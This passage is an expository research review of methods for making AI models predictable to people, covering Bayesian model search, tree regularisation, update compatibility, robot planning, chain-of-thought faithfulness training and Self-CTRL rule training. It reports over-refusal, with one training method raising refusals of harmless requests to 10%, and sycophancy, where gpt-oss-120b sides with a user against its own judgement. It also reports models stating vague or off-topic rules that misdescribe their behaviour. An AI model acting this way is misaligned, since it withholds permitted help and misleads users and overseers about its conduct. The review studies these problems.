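$$p(M\mid X)\;\propto\;\underbrace{p(X\mid M)}_{\text{accuracy}}\;\times\;\underbrace{p(M)}_{\text{interpretability}}.$$

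The second factor, the prior, normally expresses what someone believes about a model before seeing the data. Lage and colleagues instead used it to measure how easily people can work out the model's output.

The accuracy factor acts as a soft threshold:

$$p(X\mid M)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-C\,\times\,\text{SILF}(1-\text{accuracy})}.$$

$Z$ and $C$ are constants. SILF is a loss that stays at zero while the model's error is below a level the developer chooses, and rises once the error exceeds it. Any two models with error below that level therefore get the same accuracy factor, even if one is several points more accurate, so their ranking depends only on the prior.

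The prior is the average, over inputs $x$, of a score based on time:

$$\text{score}(x,M)=\max\big(0,\; t_{\max}-\bar t(x,M)\big).$$

Here $\bar t$ is the average time people take to give the model's output on $x$, and $t_{\max}$ is a cap that excludes outliers. With a cap of 60 seconds, a model scores 45 if people take 15 seconds on average, and 20 if they take 40 seconds.

This is forward simulation with the model in full view. Participants saw a diagram of a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about an input that leads to a label, along with the input's values for the features in the tree. They followed the branches to the answer. People can't do this with a neural network, so the method makes 10,000 altered copies of the input, fits a small tree to the network's outputs on them, and shows participants that tree instead. If the network gives most of the copies the same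 output, the input is far from any boundary between classes, and the method gives it the top score without asking participants.

The search has four steps:

1. The developer trains a large and varied pool of models and discards those below the accuracy threshold. Lage and colleagues trained 500 trees for each of their simpler datasets and 250 neural networks for a harder one.
2. People take a quiz on one model, and their average response time gives its score.
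3. A Gaussian process estimates the response times of the untested models. This is a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from the values of similar cases and states how uncertain it is. Two trees count as similar if they give the same features similar importance.
4. The next quiz covers the model with the lowest value of $\mu-\kappa\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the estimated time, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty, and $\kappa$ is a constant that Lage and colleagues set to 1. The search then returns to step 2.

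Suppose three untested trees have estimated times of 20, 23 and 26 seconds, with uncertainties of 2, 7 and 3. The values in step 4 are 18, 16 and 23, so people take a quiz on the second tree. The first has a lower estimate, but the second might be much faster.

### Ten rounds with people

Lage and colleagues ran the search on two datasets. One describes edible and poisonous mushrooms, and the other contains census records of people who earn more or less than $50,000 a year. The participants were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning, usually nine for each mushroom model and seven for each census model. Each search had ten iterations, and in each iteration participants answered eight quiz questions about one tree.

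Response times fell during the search and ended close to those for the trees that scored best on computable measures of simplicity. The search did not use those measures, but it moved towards trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and towards trees with the fewest features on the census data. The properties that make a model easy to simulate seem to depend on the task.

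None of the differences between models was statistically significant, which Lage and colleagues attribute to the small number of participants. Practice could also have made people faster in later rounds. To check this, one person took the same quiz ten times and became only about two seconds faster. That is much less than the differences between models, but one person's results are weak evidence against a practice effect.

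The researchers first hoped to use crowdworkers. In a pilot, 33 people took a quiz on one tree and 24 on another. The average times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of 3.0 and 2.3, so the pilot could not show which tree was easier. Bringing back the same crowdworkers for every round would have been difficult, so each model got a new group, and differences between people obscured differences between models. A full search with groups of this size would have cost about $1,000 and might still have been inconclusive. The students and postdocs took all the quizzes in a search, which reduced the variation considerably.

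Even a successful search only finds the best model in the pool, without making any model easier to anticipate. It also rewards quick answers equally whether they are right or wrong. That mattered little here, since participants were more than 85% accurate on every tree. But the quizzes did not test whether people could remember how a model behaves, which a clerk who has used a sorter for a year needs to do when she has no diagram in front of her.

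The loss in accuracy is unknown, because Lage and colleagues did not report accuracy on held-out test data. Their accuracy threshold for mushroom trees was 95%, although a tree could reach 100% on the validation data. The search could therefore select a tree that was up to five points less accurate if people read it a second faster.

In *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations*, Hoernle, Gal and colleagues (2019) measured how often people guessed correctly instead of how long they took. The recordings came from a museum exhibit where students steer water through a simulated landscape. Eleven models divided each recording into periods of stable flow, and a baseline divided it at random. In their version of forward simulation, people picked which of five images the model had placed in a different period from the rest. People were right 83% of the time for the best model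 and 53% for the random baseline.

A different model, which divided the recordings into shorter periods, scored best on standard statistical criteria, so a developer who relied on those criteria would have passed over the models people understood best. However, the forward simulation results were noisy and showed no clear winner once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and recordings. An easier test with two choices did show a clear winner. The study had 240 participants but only two recordings, so it provides little evidence about which settings would suit other data.

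### A penalty that stands in for the quiz

A developer can avoid quizzes by training on something a computer can calculate, provided it tracks how hard the model is to simulate. In tree regularisation, which Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, introduced, that quantity is the length of the path through a decision tree. The network's weights $W$ minimise

$$\sum_n \text{loss}\big(y_n,\hat y(x_n,W)\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(W).$$

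To compute $\Omega$, a program fits a decision tree to the network's own outputs, prunes it, and calculates the average number of questions needed to reach an answer. If half the emails reach an answer after one question and the other half after five, $\Omega$ is 3. A network that behaves like a short tree gets a small penalty. Unlike Lage and colleagues' search, this method changes the model during training.

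Training adjusts weights by following gradients, but fitting a tree does not provide a gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network to estimate $\Omega$ directly from the weights, using earlier versions of the main network whose true path lengths were known. They used this estimate as a penalty when training the main network.

They tried the method on hospital records of sepsis patients, HIV records, speech recordings and synthetic data. On the synthetic data, networks with the tree penalty reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path of 10 questions, while networks with ordinary weight penalties needed more than 25. On the sepsis data, the tree penalty gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher for paths of 2 to 10 questions. Decision trees trained directly on the labels were less accurate. On the synthetic data, 7 of 10 training runs with a strong tree penalty produced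 trees with exactly the same structure, so what an observer had learned about a network would mostly still apply after retraining.

The tree agreed with the network on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task, so a person who followed it perfectly would still mispredict the network on 7% to 19% of them. These figures should be compared with the agreement a person could reach without the tree. If a network predicts survival for 80% of patients, someone who always guesses survival will agree with it 80% of the time.

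Wu and colleagues called the networks easier for people to simulate, but they inferred this from path length and did not time anyone. They showed trees to a sepsis specialist, who found it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation used measures of breathing. He was puzzled that the tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. A follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and others, 2019), fits separate trees to regions of the data that people define in advance, for cases where one tree is a poor match for the whole network.

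Lage and colleagues tested path length as a substitute for people by comparing it with three other measures: the number of different features along a path, the number of nodes in the tree and the number of features in the whole tree. For each pair of measures, they took the best model by one and looked up its rank by the other. The rank was sometimes very poor, so a developer who optimises the wrong measure can end up with a model that people find hard. Using the right measure on a small sample of inputs often did better than using a wrong one on 1,000.

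The evidence from people on path length is mixed. The mushroom search favoured short paths, but the census search favoured few features. The crowdworker pilot compared a tree with medium paths to one with long paths, and their average times were almost the same. However, the standard errors were large enough that the medium-path tree could have been six seconds faster, and its median time was lower, at 26.9 seconds against 30.3. Path length is a reasonable first guess for a penalty, but a developer would have to try the finished model on its users to know whether it worked.

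### Updates that don't break what users have learned

When a developer replaces a model, what users have learned about when to trust it may no longer hold. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give an example in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. A doctor uses software that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital, and she has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor continues to trust its predictions for elderly patients, even though they are now unreliable.

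For an old model $h_1$ and a new one $h_2$, they define compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{cases both models get right}}{\text{cases the old model gets right}}.$$

Ordinary training doesn't account for whether a new version of a model stays correct on the cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained models for three tasks on 200 examples, then again on 5,000. The larger dataset always improved performance, but compatibility, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, a simple model that predicted deaths in hospital, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new version got 60% of the old version's correct cases wrong.

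Their remedy is an extra loss on cases that the old model got right:

$$L_c = L(x,y,h_2)+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[h_1(x)=y]\;L(x,y,h_2).$$

$L$ is the usual label loss, and the bracket is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, so cases the old model got right count $1+\lambda$ times. The table compares two possible updates on four invented emails, assuming that an update gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. The last two columns show the extra loss with $\lambda=1$.

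| Email | Old sorter | Update A | Update B | Extra loss, A | Extra loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | right | right | **wrong** | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | 0 | 0 |

Both updates are right on three of the four emails and have the same ordinary loss, 1.93. The extra loss raises A's total loss to 2.14 and B's to 3.64, so training now favors A, which has a compatibility of 1, compared with 0.5 for B.

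Accuracy can suffer when A is not available. B corrects two errors and introduces one, so it is better than the old sorter. But a new error now weighs as much as $1+\lambda$ corrections, so if $\lambda$ is above 1, training favors the old sorter at 50% accuracy over B at 75%. In experiments on real data, Bansal and colleagues found that developers could gain some compatibility with no significant loss of performance, but that high compatibility could reduce predictive performance.

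They also tested whether compatibility matters to people. Crowdworkers played a game in which an assistant called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could instead pay for a perfect answer and break even. The true labels were random, so players couldn't learn to do the task themselves and could learn only when Marvin made mistakes, for instance on blue squares.

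At first Marvin was right 80% of the time. A player who accepted every recommendation would earn nothing on average, while one who knew exactly when Marvin erred would earn 3.2 cents per object. Halfway through the 150 objects, some players received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. If the update only removed errors, so that Marvin still failed on small blue squares but no longer on large ones, the team did better. If it introduced new errors, the team did worse than with no update, even though Marvin was more accurate, because players could no longer anticipate its mistakes and had to learn them again.

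The added loss keeps only part of an observer's knowledge of the model accurate. When an update corrects an old error, someone who had learned to expect that error will now predict the wrong output. In the game, the player loses little from this, since she only pays for an answer she could have had free. Bansal and colleagues also tried a loss that makes the new model imitate all the old model's probabilities. That would keep more of an observer's predictions correct, but it also preserves the old mistakes, and it gave a worse balance between performance and compatibility.

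Different users also rely on a model for different cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the added loss to each user's data. Using the best version for each user improved the balance between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, with gains of 60.5% for one user and 3.9% for another. Both methods preserve a user's understanding of the old model, so neither helps someone who never understood it.

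### Robots that act as people expect

A robot's output is a series of actions, and someone who watches it forms expectations as it goes along. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, built those expectations into the choice of actions. A robot that has to darken a room could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot can't easily move around, breaking the bulbs may be the cheapest plan, but nobody would expect it. The ideal plan $\pi$ minimises

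$$\text{cost}(\pi)+\alpha\cdot\text{dist}(\pi,\pi^{H}),$$

where $\pi^H$ is the plan a person anticipates and $\alpha$ sets how much her expectations count.

The robot has no access to $\pi^H$, so the method learns from labels that people provide. People watch a plan one step at a time. At each step, they name the task it seems to serve, or leave it blank if the step makes no sense to them, and say which task they expect next. A conditional random field, a statistical model for sequences, learns to predict these labels for new plans. The planner then looks for efficient plans whose predicted labels score well on two measures. *Explicability* is the share of steps with a task label. Zhang and colleagues' *predictability* is roughly the share of steps at which the person correctly expects the next task. If people can assign a task to eight of a plan's ten steps but foresee the next task at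 only five, explicability is 0.8 and predictability is 0.5.

A step can be explicable without being predictable. In one example, a rover has just picked up a resource, and the observer expects it to go to the storage area. Instead it drives towards a place it has to observe. She didn't foresee this, but she can see the purpose and labels the step "observe". When the rover then turns back without observing anything, she leaves that step unlabelled. Only her forecasts of the next task measure whether she can anticipate the robot.

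Those forecasts came from a computer program. In a simulated rover world, a set of rules supplied the labels, and planning for predictability improved both measures. Zhang and colleagues report that it made plans about 10% longer, but over their six trials the average plan grew from 23.1 to 24.6 steps, or about 6%.

The test with people covered only explicability. Thirteen people watched videos of a robot building towers from blocks. The only task label was "building tower", so there was no next task to predict. Some blocks were heavier and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones, so the least-effort plan sometimes included puzzling detours. People could assign a purpose to 97.3% of the steps in plans made with the learned labels, compared with 77.8% in the least-effort plans. They rated the plans made with the learned labels 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility,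 and the least-effort plans 6.92. Both differences are statistically significant, though the researchers had picked problems where the least-effort plan was likely to look strange. A later account of the method, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), recommends it for robots that have no model of what the person believes, because it needs only a simple labelling function.

### Reasons that help people answer

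Language models can also learn from how people respond to their written reasons. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer a question, read a model's reason, and answer again. They counted a reason as useful if the person was wrong before reading it and right afterwards, and as not useful if the person was wrong afterwards. If the person was right both times, they counted the reason as "unsure", because the person may not have needed it.

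"Right" here means the correct answer, whatever the model said, so the study measures what people learn about the task, not about the model. Suppose a model wrongly answers "no" but mentions a fact from which the reader correctly concludes "yes". Joshi and colleagues would count the reason as useful, although a reader who used it to predict the model's answer would be wrong.

On a set of questions that require several facts, only 20% of GPT-3's reasons and 15% of T5-large's were useful. Yet T5-large, a much smaller model that Joshi and colleagues had trained for the task, answered more questions correctly (67% against 60%). Whether a model got a question right was almost unrelated to whether its reason would help a person.

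The researchers then asked people related questions: a rewording, a variant with the opposite answer, and a new question that needs similar reasoning. Useful reasons helped people answer these too, and reasons that were not useful often misled them. This suggested a training signal. A good reason should help a reader answer related questions, and a language model can play the reader. The reward for each related question is

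- 1 if the stand-in reader was wrong without the reason and right with it
- 0 if it was right both times
- −1 if it was wrong with the reason.

The reward for the reason is the most common value across the related questions. When Joshi and colleagues trained T5-large with this reward and tested its new reasons on people, the share of useful reasons rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The model's own accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. The gain in useful reasons is about nine questions in a test set of about 460. The reward was also only weakly associated with people's results, which limits what training on it can achieve.

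A language model took the reader's role because the training method needs rewards more often than people can supply them. The same difficulty probably explains why a brief search for human-subject studies from 2025 and 2026 that trained models to be easier for people to anticipate found little. Hong and Roth had people predict a model's answers, but they did this to evaluate its explanations, not to train it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that studies with people are hard to scale and that recent work replaces them with language models. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a model to act on the rules it states made its behaviour itself easier to predict, raising a predictor's accuracy from 73.0% to 78.5% even when the predictor could not see the rules.

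## Language models as stand-ins for the human predictor

Lage and colleagues' mushroom search needed about 720 answers from people. Training a language model to be predictable takes far more, because the training program has to score every explanation the model tries. One run of the first method below can produce 16 explanations for each of 1,000 questions in each of six rounds, or 96,000 in all. Lage and colleagues' crowdworkers took about half a minute per question, so one guess per explanation would take about 800 hours, and each round of training would have to wait for people to finish guessing for the previous round. With language models making the guesses, a small-scale run of the whole method costs about $6.25.

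A language model can stand in for the human predictor only if explanations that help it predict also help people predict. The success of the two training methods below was measured with language models, so the evidence on whether this condition holds comes from other studies.

### Rewarding reasoning that gives the next answer away

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a language model for writing a chain of thought from which a simulator can predict its answer to an altered question. Every question has two possible answers. The training has five steps:

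1. A program makes pairs of questions. For the cue tests, it adds a hint to the original question, such as a Stanford professor's opinion about the answer, and the altered question is the same one without the hint. For the generic tests, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least".
2. The model answers both questions, writing a chain of thought each time.
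3. The simulator, a second language model, reads the original question, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicts the model's answer to the altered question.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain of thought, making up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the successful chains of thought more likely and the failed ones less likely.

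Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds.

Suppose a language model sorts an email that reports a broken kettle, and someone has added the note "The manager thinks this is not a complaint." The model answers "other", reasoning that the customer only wants a delivery. Without the note, it answers "complaint". A simulator that reads the reasoning will predict "other" in both cases, so the reasoning fails the test. The rewritten reasoning might be that the email reports a fault and looks like a complaint, but the model will defer to the manager. The simulator can then infer that the answer without the note is "complaint".

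Write $x_o$, $r_o$ and $y_o$ for the original question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and $x_c$ and $y_c$ for the altered question and the model's answer to it. The simulator $g$ makes one prediction with the reasoning and one without:

$$F_{\text{reasoning}} = \mathbb{1}[g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c], \qquad F_{\text{outcome}} = \mathbb{1}[g(x_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c].$$

Each $F$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. When $F_{\text{reasoning}} - F_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1, the reasoning helped the simulator, and when it is −1, the reasoning misled it. For a successful chain of thought $r^+$ with answer $y^+$ and a failed one $r^-$ with answer $y^-$, the loss on question $x$ is

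$$-R\,\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x)\;-\;\lambda R\,\log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big).$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to a passage, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight $R$ is 5 for reasoning that helped or misled the simulator. If $R = 1$ and the model gives the failed reasoning a probability of 0.5 and the rewritten version 0.1, the loss is $2.30 + 0.28 = 2.58$. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to $0.69 + 0.04 = 0.73$. Real passages have much smaller probabilities, but the loss pushes them in the same directions.

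The loss does not penalise the model for following a hint. In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks she wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned that this was a minor matter and answered "no". After training, it still flattered her by answering "no", but the flattery was now visible in its reasoning, where it judged the act unacceptable and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

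### Large gains on hints, small gains on everything else

In the cue tests, the simulator has to detect whether a hint changed the answer. Accuracy is a poor measure of this. The hints that Hase and Potts kept for testing changed only 16% of gpt-oss-120b's answers to general-knowledge questions, so a simulator that never suspected a hint would be right 84% of the time. They use the G-mean instead:

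$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of changed answers detected} \times \text{share of unchanged answers recognised}}.$$

A simulator that never suspects a hint scores 0, and if each question contains a new hint, so does one that always suspects a hint.

On four datasets of logic, ethics and law questions, training raised the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points. A simulator that saw the answers without the reasoning did no better than before training, so the improvement came from the reasoning. Asking a model for such reasoning is much less effective than training it. Describing the whole test in the prompt of another model, Qwen3-235B, raised its G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

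The table shows how far the improvement carries over. The first four rows are for a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers trained only on the general-knowledge questions. The last two are for Qwen3-235B, which they trained and tested on hints for an answer in one run and on hints against an answer in another.

| Test | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (used in training) | 51 | 79 |
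| School science | 55 | 90 |
| Everyday ethics | 36 | 64 |
| Medical exams | 25 | 72 |
| Hints for an answer | 34 | 72 |
| Hints against an answer | 53 | 57 |

A hint against an answer might be a comment next to it that marks it as incorrect. The model learned to explain the effect of these hints perfectly on the training questions but hardly improved on new ones. Hase and Potts link this to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

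On the generic tests, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the reasoning became slightly more useful, with the advantage of reading it growing from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 on the other. On the other two, the simulator improved just as much without the reasoning, because the model's answers had become more consistent. There was no improvement on general-knowledge questions. Neither training on hints nor training on the generic questions helped with the other.

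Another experiment suggests why hints are easier. The researchers moved the hint to the altered question, so the model had to describe in advance how it would react to a hint it had not seen. It could not know which hint was coming and ended up discussing one at random. Generic alterations pose the same problem because they can change anything. Someone who uses an email sorter also doesn't know how tomorrow's email will differ from today's, so this training mainly helps her when she already suspects a particular influence and wants to know whether it changed an answer.

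Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points. The training did not reward correct answers, and Hase and Potts expect that adding such a reward would prevent the drop. The weight $R$ causes a less obvious problem. Reasoning can only help a simulator that would otherwise have been wrong, which happens mostly when a hint has changed the model's answer. Giving these examples extra weight therefore trains the model to follow hints as well as mention them. Hase and Potts chose $R = 5$ because it kept the influence of hints roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a higher value can increase it. A developer who looked only at the simulator's score could make a model easier to manipulate without noticing.

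Most of the improvement on hints comes from the rewriting in step 4. With rewriting, the G-mean reached 78% in two hours. Training that only chose among the model's own attempts took more than ten hours to reach 78%, did worse on new hints (67% against 81%) and lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187. Rewriting is less reliable on generic questions, where it succeeds at most 70% to 80% of the time, so the method also samples 16 attempts for each of those questions.

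### Fitting the explanation to the behaviour, or the behaviour to the explanation

A chain of thought concerns one question. A user may prefer a general rule, such as what a model will refuse to do, which she can read once and apply to many requests. *Self-CTRL* trains a model so that its stated rules and its behaviour agree. The model answers a general question $q$ about itself with a rule $e$, and separately gives a response $y$ to a particular request $x$. A score $\phi(e, y)$ measures how well the two fit. Training can then change either one:

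$$L_{\text{explanation}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(e,y)\,\log p(e \mid q)\big], \qquad L_{\text{behaviour}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(e,y)\,\log p(y \mid x)\big].$$

Explanation training makes the model more likely to produce rules that fit its responses, while behaviour training makes it more likely to produce responses that fit its rules. Mixed training gives each loss half the weight.

In one request from the experiments, a user asks the model to read university applications and point out minority candidates who might struggle with the university's "traditional values". The untrained model offers to help, even though its rule forbids discriminatory content. Behaviour training makes it refuse. After explanation training, it still offers to help, but its rule now forbids only things such as recipes for explosives. Both kinds of training make the model consistent with its rule, but only explanation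 training leaves the user to discover that she dislikes the policy.

In the first experiment, the model's explanations could be scored exactly. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to write sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half the coins, they also taught it to state the probability. They then gave it explanation training on 40 of the other 50 coins, scoring each stated probability by how likely it made the model's own flips. If the model writes 70 heads in 100 flips, a stated probability of 0.7 gets an average log-likelihood of −0.61 per flip, compared with −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.76 for 0.9.

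On ten coins held out of this training, the match between the stated probabilities and the model's flips rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. A comparison model that had learned the true probabilities of the 40 coins reached 0.62. The predictor here is a formula whose only information about a coin is its stated probability, so the model can score well only by stating an informative one. A language model used as the predictor would also have its own knowledge to draw on.

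### Rules about refusal

The second experiment used requests that test a model's limits, sorted into ten categories such as privacy or hate speech. For each category, Llama-3.1-8B had to write a rule of two or three sentences saying what it would refuse and what it would do. No formula can score such a rule, so eight jurors, all the same model with different prompts, judged whether each response complied with it. Four of the prompts were for ethical theories such as utilitarianism, and four were for their opposites.

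To test the result, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 400 borderline requests and predict whether the trained model would refuse each one, with and without the model's rule. They report the normalised simulatability gain, which is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the rule provides. In a second test, Gemini read the rule and wrote new requests that the trained model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The table also gives approximate accuracies with the rule, calculated from the gains.

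| | No extra training | Explanation training | Behaviour training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's accuracy without the rule | 73.0% | 73.2% | 78.5% |
| Simulatability gain from the rule | −0.09 | 0.81 | −0.29 |
| Gemini's accuracy with the rule | 71% | 95% | 72% |
| Requests the model refused when its rule said it would | 36% | 92% | 62% |

Someone who reads the rules can predict the model far better after explanation training, but after behaviour training she would predict it better without them. The rules were vague before training and stayed vague after behaviour training. *Self-CTRL* suggests that training a model to satisfy a vague rule moves it towards the cautious behaviour people expect from any well-trained assistant, which an observer can anticipate without reading the rules.

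A comparison run, in which the judge saw no rule and only decided whether it would endorse the response as its own, supports this. Gemini's accuracy without a rule rose to 81.5%, higher than the 78.5% from behaviour training. The comparison shows that stated rules were not needed. It does not show that they made the model less predictable, because with 400 requests, chance alone could easily produce a 3-point difference between two runs. This is one of the few results in which training made a model's behaviour itself easier to predict, probably because the model became more conventional. A developer whose model needs to do something unusual could not rely on the same effect.

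Behaviour training also had the largest effect on safety. On HarmBench, a collection of attempts to obtain harmful content, the share of successful attacks fell from 15% to 0.5%. But the model also refused 10% of 300 harmless requests. *Self-CTRL* gives the original rate as 1% in one comparison and 3% in another, so refusals at least tripled. The researchers had tried to prevent this by adding a reward for engaging with requests and continuing ordinary instruction training. Explanation training left refusals of harmless requests at 3%. Mixed training fell in between, with a simulatability gain of 0.66, 3.5% of attacks successful and 7% of harmless requests refused.

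### Rules that agree with everything

The vaguer a rule is, the more easily a model's behaviour can be consistent with it. In early attempts, the model often reported for every category that it follows the principle "be safe". Nearly any response fits that rule under some reading of "safe", so a user can't tell from it whether the model will, for instance, list websites that publish old home addresses. The researchers therefore asked for specific criteria and gave the jurors opposing moral views, so that a vague rule would divide them.

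These measures did not fully solve the problem. One request was for a policy giving an AI assistant final say over a company's projects. The model wrote the policy both before and after explanation training. After training, its stated rule for questions about human control over AI was that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems or describe methods of suicide. All eight jurors accepted the response as compliant, although their instructions told them to reject any rule about a different topic.

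Rules like this probably help Gemini because they imply that the model will do almost anything the rules don't mention. That is useful to know, and a developer could read it as a warning. But a person who asks about AI control and gets an answer about credit cards may not infer this. Some of the rise from 36% to 92% may also come from rules that list only extreme requests, which almost any assistant would refuse.

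The researchers had wanted the jurors to estimate how likely each response was under the rule, which is closer to prediction than judging compliance. The estimates varied too little to train on, and the jurors tended to judge whether a response was good instead of whether the rule implied it. Compliance was easier to score, but many different responses can comply with the same rule, which *Self-CTRL* calls the biggest limitation of the experiment.

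To train useful rules, a developer also needs both requests the model should refuse and requests it should comply with. Qwen3-8B complied with almost every training request before training began, so its responses rarely tested the part of a rule about when to refuse, and a vague rule scored as well as a precise one. Consistency rose, but Gemini's predictions hardly improved.

### Simulators that do the task themselves

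A language model can do many tasks itself, so it can often predict an accurate model's outputs without understanding that model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tests how much this affects the results by repeating the ConSim experiments, in which a language model reads about a text classifier and predicts its outputs on new texts. The study used four simulators and three kinds of explanation: concepts, word attributions and written reasons.

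The classifier had misclassified half the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% after reading only a description of the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's output. Even a simulator that predicted all the classifier's correct outputs would have to predict 40% of its errors to reach 70% ($0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4$). The simulators were therefore making many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

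The usual safeguard, testing the simulator on the classifier's errors, is weaker when both make the same mistakes, because it relies on the simulator getting the right answer whenever the classifier is wrong. Some shared mistakes may come from ambiguous texts that would also confuse a person. But when they come from habits that language models have in common, the simulator's score will exaggerate how well people can predict the classifier.

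Explanations changed the simulators' predictions very little. For a classifier that sorts biographies by profession, one method's explanation of "dentist" listed words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another's listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Both methods had an average score of 71.2%. On film reviews, the simulators gave the correct label almost every time, whichever explanation they had read. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most with labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could not rely on their own judgement.

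ConSim tries to block this shortcut by hiding the class names. "Complaint" becomes "Class 0", so the simulator has to learn what Class 0 means from the explanations. The new study added a deliberately empty explanation, which only states that Class 0 means "complaint", and this beat every real method. Once the simulator knew what the label meant, it could go back to sorting the texts itself. If a developer used such a test as a reward, a model could earn the reward by writing explanations that reveal the labels without describing how it chooses between them.

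The four simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, showed a different pattern from the rest. The gains from explanations were small but often statistically significant, and the researchers say their results do not prove that simulators ignore explanations. The study shows that a simulator's score is weak evidence of whether an explanation would help someone, but no people took part, so the same explanations might still help people. Those who can't do the task themselves, like most of the hotel-review readers in Arora and colleagues' study, might need an explanation that a language model can do without.

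Hase and Potts partly guard against the shortcut by comparing each prediction with one made without the reasoning, and by choosing generic questions on which the simulator's own answer differs from the model's. But the simulator is itself a language model, so these may not be the questions on which the model's answers surprise people.

### Help for weak simulators, harm for strong ones

Hints and multiple-choice questions are artificial. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave models requests taken mostly from real conversations with chatbots and looked for strange behaviour in the responses. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When an investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the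 mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

The investigating model ran 5 to 15 such edits for each behaviour and wrote an explanation. To test prediction on these behaviours, which nobody had planted, the researchers then turned the edits into yes-or-no claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

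They used these claims to train models in two ways. The first was to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer the yes-or-no claims about their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new conversations, on conversations from a different source and on questions with hints, which the training had not targeted. They ended up about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that was given the same conversations. A different model trained on the same records predicted the behaviour just as well. The models therefore succeeded by learning from past behaviour, which an outsider can also do, and there was no sign that they used private information about themselves.

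In the second, the models learned to write open-ended explanations, which would be more useful to a person because they can include a cause she hasn't thought of. Karvonen and colleagues had other models read these explanations and judge the claims. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones. Their confident, specific statements about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

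The same explanations can help a weak simulator and hurt a strong one. Suppose the explanations point to the right prediction 70% of the time, and every simulator follows them. A weak simulator that is right 60% of the time without them improves to 70%, while a strong one that starts at 85% falls to 70%. Rewarding explanations for improving the weak simulator's accuracy would train the model to produce more of them.

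The study included no human predictors, but its result suggests that a developer has to know how well the intended users already predict the model before choosing a simulator. An explanation that helps someone new to an email sorter may mislead a clerk who has used it for a year, and it may start to mislead the new user as she learns.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's activations help a strong model predict these behaviours. None of the three tools they tried, which included sparse autoencoders, led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the feature that an edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The output of one tool explicitly described the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the true claims. The predictor could read the tools' output but was not allowed to use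 the tools to change the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was meant to predict.

### People and model judges on the same task

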